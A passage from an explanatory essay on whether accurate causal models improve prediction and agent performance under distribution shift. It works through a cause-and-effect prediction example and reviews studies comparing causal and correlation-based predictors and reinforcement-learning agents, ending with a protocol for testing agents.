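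| SID | The same | The same | It has the right arrows but the wrong strengths |
| Held-out interventions | The model's predictions and a system to experiment on | New experiments | The test omits the intervention that matters |
| Switch points | Choices under announced interventions, and the agent's utility function | Many questions for each probability | An unknown reward produces the same choices |
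| Extraction from goals | Choices between goals | About n questions for each transition | It has the wrong arrows between variables that change together |
| Compression and distinction | Output probabilities and the exact rules | Many pairs of sequences | It tracks states but not causes |
| Further training on small datasets | Permission to train the model, and the true states | Many training runs | It has learned the state but not the effects of actions |
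| Probing | Activations and labelled states | Labelled examples and one classifier per variable | The network contains the information but doesn't use it |
| Editing | The ability to change activations, and a hypothesis about them | Finding the right activations | The network uses a correlation that an intervention would break |

When several models fit an agent's behaviour, asking more questions of the same kind may not show which one it has learned. Nayebi points out that if an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden processes can produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given length.

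The betting example shows the same problem. An agent with a correct model of the signal machine and one with a correct model of the timer machine would both switch at 0.8, however often we repeated the offer. To tell them apart, we could offer a bet on the button instead, and say that somebody will force the button down with probability q and otherwise force the light on. The agent with the signal machine model would then switch at 0.5, and the other at 0.8.

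## Testing whether a more accurate causal model improves performance under shift

An agent with an accurate causal model does not always perform better after a shift than one that has learned only correlations. Experiments have given conflicting results, but a small example shows how they could all be right.

### How the same predictor can win and lose

Suppose a program has to predict Y from its cause X and its effect Z, where

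- Y = X + noise
- Z = Y + noise

X and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X might be a patient's exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness and Z the patient's temperature, each measured relative to its average.

The best prediction of Y from X alone is X itself. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise in Y. The best prediction from X and Z is their average, (X + Z)/2, which has an error of 0.5.

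Now suppose a clinic mixes up its patients' temperature readings, so that Z has the same variance as before (3) but is independent of X and Y. The prediction from X still has an error of 1. The error of the prediction from both becomes

1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2

where the three terms come from the half of X that the prediction leaves out, the noise in Y, and half of Z.

If a share p of the readings are mixed up, the average error of the prediction from X and Z is 0.5(1 − p) + 2p. This is less than 1 when p is below one third, so the predictor that uses Z is then better on average. The predictor that uses only X is better in the worst case.

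The ranking also depends on which process changes, and by how much:

| Change after training | Error using X | Error using X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X varies twice as widely | 1 | 0.5 |
| The noise in Z has twice the variance | 1 | 0.75 |
| The noise in Z has five times the variance | 1 | 1.5 |
| Z is independent of X and Y | 1 | 2 |
| Y is 2 higher than before at every value of X | 5 | 1.5 |

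Ignoring Z is better only once the variance of its noise has more than tripled. In the last row, something new makes every patient sicker. Their temperatures also rise, so Z reflects part of the change, but X does not.

Neither predictor makes full use of a causal model. An agent that knew the whole model, and knew which patients' readings were mixed up, would ignore Z for those patients, with an error of 1, and use it for the others, with an error of 0.5. Richens and Everitt's theorem, that robust agents must have learned a causal model, applies to agents that know what has changed. It doesn't imply that a predictor should discard everything except causes, although many of the experiments test that idea.

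### Tests with known causal graphs

In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) gave otherwise similar models different amounts of causal information. They generated random causal graphs with 10 or 20 variables and no hidden common causes. In each test, a new intervention set one variable at random, and the models had to predict every variable from the others.

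All the models had the same design, with one small neural network per variable. They differed in which inputs each network could use and in how they were trained:

| Model | Inputs used to predict a variable | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | Its direct causes | Observational |
| Learned graph | Its estimated direct causes | Observational and interventional |
| Causes and effects | Its direct causes and direct effects | Observational |
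| Effects only | Its direct effects | Observational |
| No graph | All other variables | Observational |
| No graph, trained to adapt | All other variables | Interventional |

The training sets ranged from 100 to 10,000 samples, and the plots show results for up to 2,000. With little data, the models with a true or learned causal graph predicted better than those without one. The advantage was larger when the graph was sparse and when it had 20 variables instead of 10.

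We would expect this if the graph helps mainly by removing irrelevant inputs. In ordinary linear regression, estimating k weights from n samples adds roughly k/n of the noise variance to the error. With 100 samples, 19 inputs add about 19 per cent of the noise variance, compared with 1 per cent for a single input. With 2,000 samples, 19 inputs add only about 1 per cent.

By 1,000 samples, all the models had similar average scores on sparse graphs with 20 variables, and the models without a graph scored slightly higher than the model with the true graph. The model that used both causes and effects had the best average across the settings tested. The model that used only effects did worse than either model that had the true causes.

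However, the averages hid a serious failure. When an intervention set a variable Z, models that used effects could be badly wrong about Z's direct causes, because they still used Z to predict them. The models that used only causes kept their accuracy. In a sparse graph, this problem affects only a few of the 20 predictions, so a model can fail badly on them and still have the better average.

Four of the models learned from the same kind of observational data, so the differences between them are fairly clear evidence of the graph's effect. The learned-graph model is harder to judge because it also used interventional data. With few samples, it clearly did better than the ordinary model without a graph, but so did the model that used interventional data without a graph, so part of its advantage may have come from the interventional data.

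Scherrer and colleagues also retrained the models on a few samples collected after the intervention. The models with a graph improved faster. Those without one tended to overfit when they had only 1 to 10 new samples, and retraining changed many of their networks that the intervention had not affected. In the model with the true graph, retraining mostly changed the network for the variable that the intervention had set.

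### Sixteen prediction tasks with real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) got a very different result with real data. They used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train models in some domains and test them in another.

They sorted the features using published research and their own judgement. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. A larger "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affected the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure,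 were probably effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for their main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the best models that used every feature were more accurate than the best models that used only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between domains when models used every feature. It fell less with only causal features in just one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model gave everyone the most common label.

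Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where such effects were available. This surprised Nastl and Hardt, because the effects were of little use by themselves and in two tasks led to extremely poor predictions in the new domain. The last row of the X, Y and Z table shows one way effects can help.

In the eight tasks with enough domains to test them, no method that automatically looks for stable relations did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. One such method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Algorithms that try to recover the causal graph rarely found any direct causes. One identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more likely a result.

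### Wrong labels, missing causes and mild shifts

Nastl and Hardt may have put features in the wrong groups. To check, they removed each causal feature in turn, added other features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tested 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of the smaller sets did better in the new domain than all the features together.

The exceptions came from a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where accuracy improved when the model's inputs left out the skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the student's success, so these exceptions don't support using only causes as inputs.

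Missing causes are a more serious problem. The theory behind causal predictors requires the data to include every direct cause of the outcome, but several of the causal sets contained only four or five features. If an unrecorded cause changes between domains, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome will change too.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that hidden confounders explain the result. For instance, a US state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. A model trained in one state would then learn a relation between income and food stamps that does not hold in another. Other features can carry information about the hidden cause, even if they have no effect on the outcome.

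They compared the three sets of features on eight datasets. The table shows average accuracy in new domains, in per cent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (penalises differences in error between domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

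The strictly causal set was the worst for every method. But the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set of features for three of the five methods, so the results are much stronger evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes than against removing those that are implausible as causes. *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 presentation of the work, reports an even larger gap between ordinary training and IRM, with accuracies in new domains of 80.9 and 65.5 per cent respectively.

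The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is less direct. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the relation between them all changed across domains. Hidden confounders would produce this pattern, but so could several unrelated changes. In simulations that included a hidden confounder, adding features that the confounder influenced did reduce the error.

The changes between domains may also have been too mild to favour causal predictors. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features performed best only after a strong shift. They also point out that if domains are just reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This would apply if people with the same features had the same chance of the outcome everywhere, and only the mix of people differed.

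The datasets also contained few features that could fail as badly as the mixed-up temperature readings. By Reddy and colleagues' count, the features mainly cause the outcome in 11 of the 16 datasets, and the other five contain far fewer effects of the outcome than causes of it. The results might differ for a medical dataset with many symptoms and test results.

These replies explain why the theory did not apply, but they do not help someone whose data have the same problems. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to find real datasets where the methods work. They suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, or deaths in hospital after a change of computer system, where the way staff record or treat illness may change sharply. They also note that causal effects themselves vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results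 in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

### When causal knowledge does help prediction

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why predictors based on stable features often perform worse than predictors trained in the ordinary way. The training domains may not be enough to identify which features are stable, and even the correct stable features may predict poorly in the domain where the model will be used.

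They illustrate a better use of causal knowledge with an example in which skin cancer has two causes and two symptoms. The new patients have a different range of skin tones, which changes how one symptom looks. A model that uses only the two causes is safe under this shift, but if the shift doesn't affect the other symptom, adding that symptom is just as safe and makes predictions more accurate. If the graph is known and there are no hidden confounders, the best stable set includes every feature except the effects of the outcome that have shifted and anything downstream of them.

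Often we don't know whether a symptom has shifted, but comparing the candidate models on a few labelled cases from the new population can help. Kostin and colleagues proved for linear models that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and its rivals. With far fewer cases, no method can reliably exploit that difference.

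In the temperature example, the two predictors' errors differ by 1 if the readings are mixed up, but only by 0.05 if the noise in Z has 2.8 times its usual variance. Exploiting the smaller difference would take about 20 times as many cases. Picking the model with the lowest observed error can take up to 400 times as many, because the number of cases this method needs generally grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in error. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after large shifts, which also make it easiest to tell which candidate is right.

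Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods which force a model's features to look the same in every domain can also remove information about the real causes. If older patients are more common in one hospital, for instance, such a method might discard age even though it affects the illness. With only a few training domains, nobody can check that the remaining features are stable. Vuong and colleagues had better results with a method that aligned the domains while preserving information about the causes.

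Some studies with real data do favour causal methods. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) tested a method that tries to separate causal from misleading features in molecules. On one dataset of chemical reactions, its root mean squared error was higher than a standard method's under familiar conditions (4.41 compared with 4.10) but lower after a shift (5.53 compared with 5.74). The causal method therefore has a lower mean squared error overall only if more than about 53 per cent of cases come from the shifted conditions.

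*CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide the creation of new features, without restricting the model to known causes. In tests that changed the inputs but preserved the causal relations, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On US census data, it kept 91 to 95 per cent of its performance when the state or year changed. One rival method did worse than the original features in two of the three census tests. *CAFE* was compared only with other ways of creating features, so its results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that discarding features is harmful.

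### Agents that learn shortcuts

A bad choice of inputs can also ruin an agent's policy. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent could see four physical measurements, such as the angle of the pole, and eight extra signals. During training the extra signals indicated the best action, but in the test they were random noise.

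The survey compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a version that could see only the four physical measurements:

| Version of the task | Standard agent, training | Standard agent, test | Masked agent, training | Masked agent, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The standard agent lost 95 to 97 per cent of its score, while the masked agent's score barely changed. But the researchers chose the mask by hand, knowing which signals would fail. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent can lose by relying on a shortcut, not whether it could have found the right mask by itself.

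The heavy pole shows the same trade-off as the temperature example. The standard agent scored 144 points higher than the masked agent in training conditions but 333 points lower in the test. The standard agent would have the higher average score if the signals failed in fewer than about 30 per cent of episodes.

Removing a feature can also harm performance when the feature carries information about a hidden cause. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested this in three simulated decisions about drug doses, prices and advertising bids. The best choice depended on a hidden variable, such as a patient's sensitivity to the drug. A noisy signal reflected this variable but did not affect the outcome. Agents that used the signal earned an average reward of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for agents that ignored it. The test did not include a distribution shift, but the result supports Reddy and colleagues'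 argument for keeping informative features that are not causes.

Other studies have agents learn the causal graph of their environment and use it to predict what their actions will do. *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng et al., 2025) compares these causal models with "dense" ones, which use every variable to predict every other. In most environments, both predicted familiar situations about equally well. When objects or markers were in positions that had not occurred in training, the causal models kept most of their accuracy and predicted better than the dense ones.

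Ignoring irrelevant inputs should help here, because unfamiliar values of an input can't affect a model that doesn't use it. The rules of the environment stayed the same, and Cao and colleagues note that their method does not handle changing rules.

Their method also recovered more accurate graphs than two earlier causal methods and made better predictions in the unfamiliar situations. In the most complicated of three simulated chemistry tasks, its graph accuracy (F1) was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for an earlier method that used the same kind of statistical test. However, the method used its current graph to decide how to explore and then learned from the data it collected, so better data could have improved both the graph and the predictions, as random actions did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments.

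### A protocol for testing an agent

To test whether a better causal model would help a particular agent, we have to change the causal model while keeping the training data the same. Every version of the agent should learn from the same records, with the same share of random actions, and have the same network size and amount of tuning. We can then compare versions that have no causal graph, a learned graph and, in a simulator, the true graph. If even the true graph does not help, there is little reason to put more effort into learning an accurate one.

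A version with randomly placed arrows, like the one Ghosh and colleagues used for noughts and crosses, is also a useful comparison. If it does as well as the version with the true graph, the benefit probably comes from using fewer inputs rather than the right ones.

We can also start with the true graph and add errors in stages, retraining on the same records each time. This is an experiment on graph accuracy, whereas comparing models that happened to learn better or worse graphs is only an observational study. Some of the added errors should change the predicted effects of the agent's actions.

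The tests should change one mechanism at a time, by small and large amounts. For the machine with the button and the light, we could have an attendant press the button at random in one test, and we could weaken the wire in another. If both changed at once, we would not know which had caused a failure. Combinations are worth testing later, since a model may perform well under each change separately but not under both together.

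We should not use results from the shifted conditions to choose between versions of a model before the final test. Nastl and Hardt selected their models using only data from the training domains. If the agent will be able to collect some data after a real shift, we should give every version the same amount and report its performance before and after it adapts.

The results for each shift should appear separately, followed by the worst case and an average weighted by how often each shift is likely to occur. The choice of shifts can reverse the ranking, as the temperature example shows. Suppose each shift in the table below occurs in 10 per cent of cases and nothing changes in the rest:

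| Shifts included | Average error, X only | Average error, X and Z | Worst error, X only | Worst error, X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X varies twice as widely; Z is mixed up | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 2 |
| The same two, and Y rises by 2 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 5 | 2 |

The predictor that uses only the cause performs better in the worst case than the other predictor if the process that produces Y never changes. If that process can change, the cause-only predictor performs worse both on average and in the worst case.

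The drop in performance is a poor measure by itself, because a model that was useless before the shift may not get any worse. We should report actual scores and include a trivial policy for comparison, such as always choosing the same action. This would have exposed the hospital model that gave everyone the same label.

Detecting small differences also takes many trials. If one agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent, each must be tested in about 560 independent trials for the gap to reach two standard errors. Repeated trials of a single trained agent do not show how much results vary between training runs, so the trials should cover several copies of each version, trained from different random starting points.
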